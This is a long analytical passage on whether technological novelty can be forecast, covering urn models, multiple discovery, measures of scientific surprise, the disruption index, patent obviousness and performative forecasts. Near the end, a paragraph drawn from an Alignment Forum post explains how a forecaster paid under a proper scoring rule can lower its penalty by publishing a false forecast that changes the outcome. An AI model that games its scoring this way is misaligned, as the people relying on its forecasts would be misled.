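The estimate assumes that the future resembles the past and that the order of the observations does not matter. Both assumptions are doubtful for inventions, because one invention makes others possible. Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things one step away from what already exists. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a model.

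Their model is an urn of coloured balls. At each step somebody draws a ball, puts it back and adds $\rho$ more balls of the same colour, so that familiar things become more common. If the colour has never come up before, the person also adds $\nu + 1$ balls in colours that the urn did not contain. Each novelty thus brings further novelties within reach. When $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, the number of different colours $D$ drawn after $n$ steps grows roughly as

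$$D(n) \propto n^{\nu/\rho}$$

This pattern, called Heaps' law, also describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer. With $\nu = 2$ and $\rho = 4$, a hundred times as many draws yields ten times as many colours. The chance that the next colour is new is about $(\nu/\rho)\,D/n$. After 10,000 draws and 400 colours, that chance is 2%. Good–Turing estimation would give only about 1.1%, because the order of the draws matters in this urn. A forecaster would therefore do better to use the growth curve.

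*Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) reports that an urn model reproduces the observed patterns when its set of possible colours expands, but not when the urn contains every colour from the start, however many there are. The expansion that makes it impossible to list future novelties can therefore also produce them at a steady and predictable rate.

The model's data come from sources such as written texts, Wikipedia edits and records of people listening to music online, where a listener's first encounter with an old song counts as a novelty. Few of these events are historically new. The model's colours also carry no information about what they represent, so it cannot distinguish a new kind of lamp from a new flavour of crisps.

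### The same discovery twice

Two people often make the same invention or discovery independently, which would be odd if inventions depended wholly on the inspiration of particular people, as Schumpeter sometimes suggested. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 cases, including the calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, by Darwin and Wallace. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal case. He thought many discoveries that seem to have a single author would have had several if other researchers had not stopped work when they read that somebody had already made them.

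If Merton was right, forecasters need not worry much about individuals. Without Newton, somebody else would have found calculus at about the same time. A gifted person's early death would affect who made a discovery more than when it was made.

The lists don't quite prove this. They leave out the discoveries that nobody made although the time was ripe, and they sometimes count two different achievements as one. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed how much multiple discovery chance alone could explain. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, then on average two or more people will grab the same apple in 264 cases, and 368 apples will have no taker. Multiple discovery can therefore be common even when more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade.

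Price's apples also show how a total can be predictable. The pickers will take about 632 different apples, rarely more than 20 above or below that, but nobody could say in advance which ones. The forecast depends only on the number of people and the number of apples, although in real research nobody knows the equivalent of the number of apples.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Unlike the blind apple pickers, inventors are trying to achieve something, and a forecaster can use that. *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, illustrates this with chess. An amateur playing a much stronger opponent cannot predict the opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well. But the amateur can predict with great confidence that the opponent will win. In a follow-up post, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky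 explains that he can predict a win for the world champion Garry Kasparov because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do and believes that Kasparov is good enough to do it.

This unpredictability is different from randomness. Suppose a machine replaces Kasparov and picks each move at random, using the odds the amateur would have given for Kasparov's choice. The machine's moves would be just as unpredictable to the amateur, but the amateur should no longer expect it to win. A strong player's surprising moves all tend towards winning, so an observer can predict the outcome more confidently than the moves.

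Similarly, an observer in 1985 who thought the laboratories were capable could have predicted a blue LED without predicting which material it would use. But the comparison with chess is imperfect, because every game of chess ends, while a research problem may have no solution, or none that anyone will find for a century. To predict success, a forecaster needs evidence that the researchers are capable of solving the problem. A long trend of falling costs is evidence of this kind, as Kasparov's long record of wins was in chess.

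Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, go further and make learning to predict part of what it means for a system to keep producing new things. They call a system open-ended, for a given observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item number $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ items. The two conditions are:

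- Novelty. For what the observer knows at any time $t$, there is always a later item that is harder to predict: for every $T > t$ there is a $T' > T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.
- Learnability. Any given item becomes easier to predict as the observer sees more of what came before it: if $t < t' < T$, then $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.

In an imaginary example, an observer of lighting in 1960 might have needed 3 bits to predict the lamps of 1970 and 8 bits to predict those of 1995. This is novelty, because prediction takes more bits the further ahead the observer looks with only the knowledge of 1960. By 1985 the same observer might have learned enough to need only 4 bits for the lamps of 1995, which is learnability. The two conditions don't conflict, since the bits needed can rise with distance into the future and still fall for any given lamp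 as the observer learns.

Static on a television fails the first condition once the observer has learned that it is random, and a set that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second. Hughes and colleagues say that AlphaGo, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go better than any human, meets both conditions. Expert players found its moves improbable, but they did better against it after studying them. During training, it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had learned from its earlier ones.

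Hughes and colleagues define novelty relative to an observer, so it is what this report calls surprise. Their definition does not cover whether a lamp existed before, but it does make the claim of Cao and colleagues more exact. Understanding the patterns of innovation would end the surprises only if the observer's model eventually became good enough to predict everything that came later. Better prediction alone would not be enough, because in an open-ended system the observer keeps getting better at prediction and the surprises still continue.

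Real technology probably doesn't strictly satisfy the second condition. The working zinc selenide laser of 1991 presumably made gallium nitride seem less promising, so for a while knowing more history made predictions worse.

### Selected trends, broken trends and missing ones

The most obvious objection to the cost forecasts is that researchers choose technologies that already show a trend. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and sugar. They applied this test to each complete series, which a forecaster in 1975 could not have done because the later data did not yet exist. Lafond and colleagues also acknowledge that their data come from previously published experience curves, not a representative sample of products. A device that researchers abandoned, such as the zinc selenide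 LED, never gets a long price history.

This selection probably makes the published results somewhat better than a forecaster would have achieved at the time, though it doesn't fully explain them. Choosing technologies that improved makes a forecast of improvement more likely to come true, but it doesn't make the errors grow with the horizon as the formula predicts. The formula also works for a product with no drift, where the forecast is today's cost with a range around it.

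Trends also break, as Popper and Schumpeter warned. But Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts include the years in which trends broke, so the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not "so large and so common" as to prevent forecasting. Their finding covers a few dozen products over at most 20 years, and it might not hold for a longer period. Some trends may also have lasted because firms planned around them, as chip makers did with Moore's law.

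A better defense of Cao and colleagues is that costs may be predictable only where innovation has become routine. Baumgärtner and Farmer themselves observe that solar panels have hardly changed physically, so the best-known success of this kind of forecasting may owe more to bigger factories and practice than to anything new to the world. If all the smooth curves were like that, they would support the paradox.

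The cost of hard disks fell by about 44% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. From the late 1990s, manufacturers read the disks with sensors based on giant magnetoresistance, an effect physicists had discovered only in 1988, in which a magnetic field greatly changes a material's electrical resistance. Someone extending the cost trend in 1985 could not have described these sensors, but did not need to. The effect was still new, even though people expected disks to get cheaper.

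The last objection is that trends cannot be used to forecast technologies that do not exist yet. With no past data, $m$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite variance. Even a technology in its first years is risky to forecast. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the equipment that splits water to make hydrogen, warns that costs do not always fall with experience, and that it is often unclear whether experience with one version of a technology lowers the cost of others. If production is split equally between two versions that share no experience, each is one doubling behind where it would be if all the experience were shared. If costs fall 20% per doubling, each version costs 25% more as a result.

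Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by tracking what a technology does instead of the technology itself. A data series on how much light lamps give per watt continues when a new kind of lamp replaces the filament bulb. In 1985 it would have covered white LEDs, which did not exist yet, as well as filament bulbs and fluorescent tubes. This method works only if people already want the function and measure it. In 1900 nobody had a series they could have extended to antibiotics. A forecaster might still have estimated how often medicine gains a wholly new kind of treatment, but a hospital could not have used that estimate to decide what to prepare for.

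## Are expected inventions less new or less important?

A defender of Cao and colleagues could accept that expecting an invention doesn't make it less new, but argue that expected inventions matter less. On this view, people can predict the next cheaper solar panel, but hardly anybody foresees the work that changes a field. Rescher made a similar claim, that more important innovations are less predictable, but he supported it with only a few famous cases.

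James Evans, who proposed the paradox with two others, has tested the idea on a much larger scale. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023), first released as a preprint in 2019, Shi and Evans analysed 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

### A probability for every combination

Shi and Evans describe each paper by its content, meaning the keywords that indexers or authors have attached to it, and its context, meaning the journals it cites. For patents, they use patent classification codes instead. Their model uses the papers published up to a given year to estimate how likely each combination of keywords or journals is to appear the following year.

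The model gives every keyword $k$ a share $s_{kd}$ in each of several hidden dimensions $d$, which roughly match scientific fields. A keyword's shares add up to 1. The model then calculates how well the keywords in a combination $h$ fit together:

$$F_h = \sum_{d}\,\prod_{k \in h} s_{kd}$$

Each keyword also has a prominence score. Multiplying a combination's fit by the scores of all its keywords gives the expected number of papers with that combination.

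Suppose there are only two dimensions, optics and medicine. "Laser" has a share of 0.9 in optics and 0.1 in medicine, "lens" has 0.8 and 0.2, and "insulin" has 0.1 and 0.9. The fit is 0.74 for laser and lens, and 0.18 for laser and insulin. In the preprint, Shi and Evans calculate surprisal from the fit alone, which gives 0.4 bits for the first pair and 2.5 bits for the second. Obscure keywords alone therefore don't make a combination surprising.

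To test the model, they repeatedly paired a combination that had appeared with a random one of the same size that had not, and counted how often the model had rated the first as more likely. This share, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. For content, the model scored 0.98 in biomedicine, 0.97 in physics and 0.95 for patents. For context, it scored 0.99, 0.88 and 0.83, in the same order.

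The test behind these scores is fairly easy, because most random combinations are nonsense. The patent data contain 158,073 content codes, which can form about 12.5 billion pairs. A real pair that outranked 95% of them would still rank below more than 600 million others. Shi and Evans acknowledge that their model distinguishes real papers from random combinations and that they did not measure how well it predicts everything researchers publish. So an "expected" paper in their study is one of a familiar kind, not one whose content had been forecast.

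### Five times likelier, and one hit in 180

Shi and Evans call a paper a hit if it is among the 10% most cited papers from its year. They limited this part of the analysis to work published by 2000 so that citations had time to accumulate. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely as chance to be hits, and those with the most surprising content were about twice as likely. Papers that were extreme in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

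For patents the factor was only about two. Shi and Evans attribute the difference to how people judge the work. Patent examiners, unlike scientific reviewers, don't defend the boundaries of a field, so inventors cite distant sources as readily as close ones, and an unusual mixture of sources is a weaker signal.

They sum up the biomedical result by writing that improbability can predict "up to 50% of outsized impact". This doesn't mean that half of all hits were surprising. In the preprint, they divided papers into 30 groups by content and 30 by context, making 900 cells. The two kinds of surprise are almost uncorrelated in biomedicine, so the most surprising cell should hold about 1 paper in 900. Papers there became hits at five times the usual rate, so the cell would contain about 1 hit in 180.

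Important work can also score high on one kind of surprise and low on the other. Papers that won Nobel prizes had very surprising content, but their contexts were less surprising than average. One of the 15 most cited papers of all time, which introduced a program for searching protein and DNA databases, was in the 97th percentile for surprising context and the 15th for surprising content.

The study is also limited as a test of the paradox because most of its least surprising papers combine familiar topics in familiar ways, so the comparison is partly between new work and work that isn't very new. A better test would compare expected new work with unexpected new work.

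### Inventions that people could have been waiting for

Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, come closer to this test because they studied only first-time combinations of technologies. They sorted US patents into 438 broad classes, which can form 95,703 pairs. By 2015, 63,696 of these pairs had appeared together in at least one patent. Every year, they estimated how likely each remaining pair was to appear, using the number of patents in each class and the similarity of the contexts in which the classes appeared. They ranked these pairs from 0 to 1 and treated a score above 0.68 as a prediction that the pair would soon appear.

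They call a first link suspenseful if its score had ever passed 0.68 beforehand, and surprising if its score was below 0.68 in the year before. Of the first links, 53,533 were suspenseful and 16,723 were surprising. Both counts include 9,131 links whose score had risen above 0.68 and then fallen back below it before anyone made the connection.

So about 84% of these firsts were foreseeable at some point, which is direct evidence that an expected thing can be historically new. But the standards for both "new" and "expected" are low. A link between two broad classes is a modest novelty. The threshold also lets through about a third of all pairs in any year, and inventors eventually joined two-thirds of them, so correct predictions were easy to make.

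The expected, or suspenseful, links were also more likely than average to rank in the top 5% by citations within ten years, and the longer the wait, the more likely they were to do so. Stock markets valued them more highly too. Surprising links fluctuated below the average on both measures, although a few led to major breakthroughs.

This is nearly the opposite of what Shi and Evans found for patents, but they compared unusual combinations with all others, including routine repetitions. Kwon and colleagues studied only first-time combinations, and among those, being unexpected no longer looks like an advantage.

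Field size offers another explanation for part of the result. The model's score rises with the number of patents in the two classes, so expected links tend to join busy fields, where more inventors can cite them and more money is at stake. A fair comparison would match each expected link with an unexpected one from equally busy classes. The records of two famous inventors are also evidence against the result. Surprising links made up 78 of the 153 new links in Thomas Edison's patents (51%) and 33 of the 50 in Nikola Tesla's (66%), compared with 26% in the whole dataset.

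Still, anticipation and value might go together, because people look out for the things they want. Lighting engineers waited decades for a bright blue LED because they knew what they would do with it.

### Triumphs and retractions

A newer way to measure surprise uses language models, which assign a probability to each word (or part of a word) given the words before it. The perplexity of a text is 2 raised to its average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the average surprisal is the same as if each word had been one of eight equally likely options.

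Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of abstracts from more than 2 million papers. They used five language models and included only papers that appeared after each model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised them. The models mostly agreed on which papers were surprising. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores by less than half a standard deviation, so perplexity seems to reflect more than odd phrasing.

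These are the averages for one of the models:

| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| All original research articles | 9.15 |
| Papers a panel of scientists nominated as surprising | 13.20 |
| Papers connected with *Nature*'s ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| Research articles later retracted | 12.09 |

Celebrated papers and retracted ones score almost the same on this measure. Papers with high perplexity were more common in both the most prestigious 5% of journals and the least prestigious 5%. Short-term citations at first increased with perplexity, then fell sharply. In the arts and humanities, surprising papers appeared in less prestigious journals and received fewer citations.

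This suggests that surprise widens the range of outcomes more than it raises the average, which would make it an unreliable sign of quality. It also qualifies Rescher's claim, because unimportant and mistaken work can be just as hard to predict as important work. Most of the papers date from after March 2023, so the "transformative impact" in the title is still mostly a hope.

All of these scores come from a statistical model's predictions, which don't draw on laboratory experience. "Gallium nitride" and "light-emitting diode" had often appeared together long before the bright blue LED, so a keyword model would have given the pair a low score for surprise. People were surprised in 1993 that the device worked well enough to sell. A keyword model also can't rate a concept that indexers haven't yet given a keyword.

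### Papers ahead of their time

Citations are one possible sign of a paper's importance. Another is "prescience", which Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) define in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* as how far a paper's surprisal falls in the two years after publication. If a paper's combination of topics had a probability of 1 in 1,024 when it appeared and 1 in 4 two years later, its surprisal fell from 10 bits to 2, so its prescience is 8 bits. Other researchers have then either followed the paper or arrived at the same combination of topics independently. Lockhart and colleagues allow for both, writing that such work became the norm "through leadership or luck".

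Prescience can't show that expected work is less important, because its definition allows only surprising papers to score highly. A paper that starts at 1 bit of surprise can't fall by more than 1 bit. Rescher's definition of importance partly built in the same conclusion. Some of the fall in surprise is probably also a statistical effect, because a model that badly underestimates a combination's probability one year will tend to give a higher estimate later.

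Their second measure, the rate of "emergent" research, is more useful here. Emergent research joins topics that are already converging and attracting attention, so it follows a trend that a model can detect. Chinese papers overtook American ones on this measure in 2016 and led the world by 2018. The United States and Europe remained ahead in prescient work that draws on unusual combinations of disciplines. Over roughly the same years, citations per Chinese paper rose from the lowest among the major producers to match the European Union in 2016 and the United States in 2021. This is weak evidence because much else changed in Chinese science, but there is no sign here that following foreseeable trends reduces a country's influence.

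Early work may also get less credit than it deserves. Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues (2026), in *The Innovation Recognition Paradox*, studied 261,452 papers that American scholars published alone between 2000 and 2023. They measured whether a paper still gets credit from authors who cite the papers that cited it. This credit fell slightly as surprise rose, and also fell as prescience rose. Scholars who were early to use a combination that later became popular therefore tended to lose credit to those who came after.

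That result contradicts the simple idea that surprise brings recognition. But if citations undervalue early work, surprising papers may matter more than their citation counts suggest. Biliotti and colleagues also found that women's papers appeared in less prestigious journals than equally surprising papers by men, so recognition depends on more than the work. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* adds that citation habits differ between fields, and that citation counts miss much of a paper's originality and its usefulness in technology or medicine.

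### Whether science has become less disruptive

A defender of the paradox might prefer evidence about disruption. If innovation has less effect as institutions learn to manage it, science and technology should have become less disruptive over the past century, and many researchers report that they have.

Most of them use the disruption index. It rates a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing its sources:

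$$CD = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here $N_i$ later papers cite the paper but none of its sources, $N_j$ cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and $N_k$ cite at least one of the sources but not the paper. With 10, 5 and 35 such papers, the index is (10 − 5)/50, or 0.1. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average index had been falling for decades. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies on the question, the large majority of which found a decline. Some examined the wording of patents, the sound of Brazilian dance music or images of Japanese woodblock prints instead of citations. Exceptions to the decline included fetal surgery and, after 2014, research on artificial intelligence.

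That does not amount to 105 independent confirmations. Park, Leahey and Funk compiled the inventory with two colleagues, mainly by looking for work that cites four articles on disruption, including their own. Many of the studies also use the same databases and some version of the same index.

One of the index's two known problems is that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. Such papers are more common in the early years of the data. The researchers checked 100 of them and found that 93 did have references, which the database had missed. They concluded that the measured decline mostly reflects better record-keeping.

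Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied to critics by removing every paper without references. The average paper from 2010 still ranked 15.5 percentile points lower in disruptiveness than the average paper from 1945. They also found that the critics' data included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which naturally cite nothing. The reply answers the objection about missing references fairly well.

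The other problem is harder to remove. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that reference lists have grown much longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As lists get longer, more later papers happen to cite one of a paper's sources, which raises $N_k$. If $N_k$ in the example grows from 35 to 85, the index drops from 0.1 to 0.05, although the paper is no less disruptive. After controlling for this, Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues answer that the long decline also appears in a version of the index without $N_k$. Petersen and colleagues think this version is still distorted, though less so.

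Some decline is probably real, since studies that don't use citation data find it too, but the index is a poor measure of its size. One study in the inventory found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. In that case, the share fell because scientists published a great deal of other work.

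Disruption is also a doubtful measure of importance. Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* that an author can score highly by renaming an old idea, because later authors cite the new name and forget the older literature. They have not yet tested how common this is. They also cite an analysis of 761 major breakthroughs, including Nobel-winning work, which found that virtually all built on earlier knowledge rather than overthrowing it.

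Even a large, real decline in disruption would support Cao and colleagues only if research had become more predictable over the same period and this had caused the decline. The disruption index is based on which papers later authors cite, so it doesn't measure whether anyone had predicted a paper.

### The projects that never became papers

Published papers are a biased sample of research, and that bias alone could produce Shi and Evans's result. Imagine 1,000 expected projects and 1,000 surprising ones, with 100 excellent projects in each group. Reviewers accept all the excellent work. They also accept 720 of the 900 ordinary expected projects, because these look sound, but only 100 of the 900 ordinary surprising ones, because reviewers distrust surprising work.

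| | Expected | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Excellent projects | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Published papers | 820 | 200 |
| Excellent share of published papers | 12% | 50% |

Across all the projects, surprising work was no more likely to be excellent than unsurprising work, but among those published in journals, it was four times as likely.

Shi and Evans expect that the link between surprise and impact depends on the scepticism unusual work meets in peer review. In the preprint, they warn that researchers who deliberately pursued surprising combinations would produce many nonsensical ones and far fewer successes. Weaker scepticism might also help explain why the factor is smaller for patents, since examiners have less reason to distrust unusual combinations.

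### Important, but bound to happen

Even if better data confirmed that expected work tends to have less influence, it wouldn't follow that prediction had made the work less important. Shi and Evans fitted their model long after the papers appeared, so its predictions can't have changed what anyone did or how anyone received the results.

A more likely explanation is that familiar topics are crowded. When a result looks reachable, several groups pursue it and share the citations, so each paper gets less credit, although the result may be as useful as any other.

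The word "important" is ambiguous here. It may describe an invention, meaning the difference between having it and not having it, or an inventor's contribution, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. The imaginary physicist who gave an efficient gallium nitride LED a 97% chance within ten years might have reasoned that several laboratories were close. If so, each laboratory's contribution was to make the LED available perhaps a year or two sooner, but the LED would have saved as much electricity per hour either way.

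High predictability doesn't make an invention less important, but it may well make the inventor's contribution less important, since others are likely to make the same invention soon. Citations reflect both kinds of importance, because authors cite a paper partly for being useful and partly for being first.

### New, but obvious

Patent law distinguishes whether an invention is new from whether it would have been obvious, because officials must decide which inventions deserve a temporary monopoly. US law has a separate test for each.

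An invention fails the first test if a single earlier source already discloses every part of it, in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. Lawyers say such a source "anticipates" the invention, but they don't mean that anybody expected it. A forecast that lamps would become five times as efficient would not have anticipated the blue LED in this sense. Even a forecast that named gallium nitride would probably not have done so if it didn't explain how to grow the crystal. As in MacIntyre's story about the wheel, a prediction destroys novelty only if it discloses the invention itself.

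The second test, which concerns predictability, is whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The law assumes this person knows all the relevant earlier work. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor attached to a fixed pivot. Engineers already had adjustable pedals and such sensors, and the Court held that combining them was obvious. It told judges to ask whether an improvement is more than "the predictable use of prior art elements according to their established functions".

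A pedal can therefore be new, because nobody has made exactly that pedal before, and still fail the test for obviousness, because any competent engineer could have predicted it. The law would hardly need a separate test for obviousness if predictable things could not be new.

A patent rewards a contribution. If an ordinary engineer would soon have combined the pedal and the sensor anyway, the public gains little by granting somebody a monopoly on the result, even though the pedal may be useful in millions of cars. So the law's refusal to reward predictable inventions doesn't imply that they are worth less, though Cao and colleagues might argue that it does.

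In patent law, it also matters which part of an invention was predictable. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed judges to count a long-felt need and the failures of others as evidence that an invention was not obvious. By that standard, the long wait for a bright blue LED counts in its inventors' favor, because very few people knew how to make one even though everyone could predict its uses.

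### A study that could settle it

The existing studies look back at successful work and measure surprise with models that nobody consulted at the time. A study would have to begin before the research it examines to avoid both problems.

A large funding agency could test whether expected inventions are less important. It would collect proposals, including unusual ones that it would normally turn down, and exclude only those that are unsafe or incompetent. Independent forecasters would estimate the chance that anybody, including the applicants, will reach each proposed result within ten years. The agency would then choose which proposals to fund by lottery. After fifteen years, assessors who had not seen the forecasts would judge how useful each result had become, from evidence such as products, treatments and costs saved, and would count failures as zero. To separate the importance of the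 invention from that of the contribution, the agency would check how often somebody else reached the same result when a proposal lost the lottery.

To test whether prediction itself makes results less useful, the agency would also have to publish a random half of the forecasts and keep the other half secret. If expected results were equally minor in both halves, forecasters would simply be good at recognising minor work. If they were less useful only where the forecast was public, that would support the mechanism proposed by Cao and colleagues. The study could be a manageable size. With 200 projects in each half, a standard test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 10% of projects in one half and 20% in the other had important results, though comparing only the expected projects would require more projects overall.

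The design would miss any discovery that no applicant or forecaster could have described at the start of a project, because forecasters can rate only what somebody has proposed. The assessors would have to record these discoveries separately, and if most of the important results were among them, Rescher would have been right about importance after all.

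## What happens when people act on a technology forecast

Publishing half the forecasts in such a study and hiding the rest is worthwhile only because people may behave differently after reading a forecast. A forecast is self-defeating if it becomes false because people believe it and act on it, and self-fulfilling if it becomes true for the same reason. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. If the same were true of technology, belief in a forecast could prevent the change it predicts. Cao and colleagues would then have a mechanism for their paradox that doesn't depend on Popper's arguments about knowledge.

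### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for people's reaction in advance. They distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one. If $P$ is the published prediction and $p$ is what then happens, people's reaction is a function $R$ with $p = R(P)$. A public prediction $P^*$ comes true if

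$$R(P^*) = P^*$$

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that one exists whenever $R$ is continuous and bounded.

Imagine a town where solar panels earn less when many households own them, because all the panels sell electricity in the same sunny hours. If households expected nobody else to buy panels, 80% of them would. Each extra 10 points in the published forecast $F$ puts off another 5% of households, so that

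$$\text{adoption} = 0.8 - 0.5F$$

A forecaster who publishes 80% will see only 40% adopt. Publishing 40% would also be wrong, because 60% would then adopt. But if the forecaster publishes $0.8/1.5$, or about 53%, about 53% will adopt.

At least one forecast must come true even when people act on it. Adoption can't be lower than a published forecast of 0% or higher than one of 100%, so as the published figure rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, adoption has to equal it somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general theorem that covers many quantities at once.

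A forecast can be correct and still reduce the change it predicts. In this town, a correct forecast leaves adoption 27 points lower than if households had expected no one else to buy.

Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know exactly how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. Suppose only half the households believe it and the rest go on expecting no other buyers. Adoption is then $0.8 - 0.25F$, and the correct forecast is 64% instead of 53%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

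If households decide again every year, the forecaster can learn by trial and error. Using each year's adoption rate as the next year's forecast gives forecasts of 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on, which approach 53%. The errors shrink because adoption changes by less than the forecast does. If each 10-point change in the forecast changed adoption by 15 points, the errors would grow.

The solar households are what Palacio-Vera calls "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, while "trackers" do the same as others. Buyers of the first telephones were presumably trackers, since a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. When people are trackers, more than one forecast may be able to come true. Suppose 5% of people will buy a new kind of telephone whatever happens, 10% will never buy one, and the rest want to follow the majority. A forecast of either 5% or 90%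 would then be correct if people believed it. Palacio-Vera concludes that the main obstacle to a correct public forecast about trackers is getting people to believe the forecaster. A correct forecast about trackers is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

### When no forecast is right

Some reactions to a forecast aren't continuous. Suppose a company wants to surprise its rivals, and will launch a product if and only if the published forecast is that it won't. Either forecast, "launch" or "no launch", would then be false. Takács's superintelligence with the red and blue bulbs had the same problem.

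Probabilities don't necessarily help. If the company launches only when the published chance of a launch is below 50%, a forecast of 49% guarantees a launch and a forecast of 51% rules it out. No published probability is correct, because the company's behaviour jumps at 50%.

Perdomo's partial solution is to randomise. The forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 49.9% or 50.1%. Over many such companies, half will launch, so if the forecasts are rounded to the nearest percentage point, events given a 50% chance will have happened half the time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn from data to make forecasts this good, however abruptly people react and without knowing beforehand how they will react.

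But such forecasts may be worthless. Suppose an event always happens with whatever probability the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 50% would be right on average but explain none of the variation in what happened, while a forecast of 100% would be right every time. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of whether they are right on average and still have the largest possible errors.

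The Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster paid for accuracy may not want to publish the forecast that comes true. Suppose the chance of a launch is 20% plus half the published chance, so that a forecast of 40% is correct. Probability forecasts are usually penalized by the square of their distance from the outcome, where a launch counts as 1 and no launch as 0. The correct forecast has an average penalty of 0.24. Publishing 0% lowers the true chance to 20%, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and the average penalty is only 0.20 even though the forecast is wrong.

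These difficulties matter more for forecasts about one company than for forecasts about a market. Thousands of buyers have different incomes and tastes, so they don't all change their minds at the same published number, and their combined reaction is fairly smooth. A market forecast is therefore more likely to have a version that stays correct after people react to it than a forecast of what one firm will launch.

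### A railway that everybody expects

If people innovate to profit from what others have not foreseen, an accurate forecast might remove their reason to innovate. The American economist Frank Knight, whose idea of uncertainty Henrekson and colleagues wanted to see in growth models, examined this problem in *Theories of Profit; Change and Risk in Relation to Profit*, a chapter of his 1921 book. John Bates Clark, an older American economist, had argued that profit comes from change. In his account, an inventor's firm earns the difference between old and new costs until competition passes that gain on to everyone else. Knight objected that Clark had not considered whether people foresee the change.

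The price of land is Knight's most familiar case. Suppose everybody knows that a railway will open in ten years and that a plot of land will then be worth 1 million dollars. If the interest rate is 5% and the land earns nothing in the meantime, buyers will bid its price up to about 614,000 dollars today. The land still becomes more valuable, but whoever buys it earns 5% a year, the same as from a loan, so nobody makes a special profit from the increase.

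Knight applied the same reasoning to invention. If people could foresee the results of research, they would hire researchers until research paid no better than other work, and inventors would earn ordinary wages. But he thought industrial progress would continue "quite as readily" as it does when results are highly unpredictable.

The argument doesn't require anyone to foresee particular inventions. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) argues that known odds are enough. A firm that knows 1 in 8 of its projects will succeed can treat the seven failures as a regular cost. Profit comes only from uncertainty that nobody can measure, so an aggregate forecast can remove the profit.

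Knight's argument is close to a direct reply to Cao and colleagues, since it separates profit from progress. His claim that progress would be just as quick is less certain, because it assumes that whoever pays for the research can recover the cost. A company that foresees a new drug may also foresee that rivals will copy it, and decide not to develop it. Copying would make the drug unprofitable even without a public forecast, but a forecast could make this worse by giving rivals more time to prepare.

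Knight added that an expected change that fails to happen has the same effect as an unexpected change that does. The buyer who paid 614,000 dollars for the plot would lose most of that money if the railway company went bankrupt. A widely believed forecast therefore removes the special gains from a change that happens on time, but creates losses if the change doesn't happen.

### Buyers who wait

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers deciding whether to adopt an innovation also think hard about when it will improve and by how much. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modeled firms facing this decision and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

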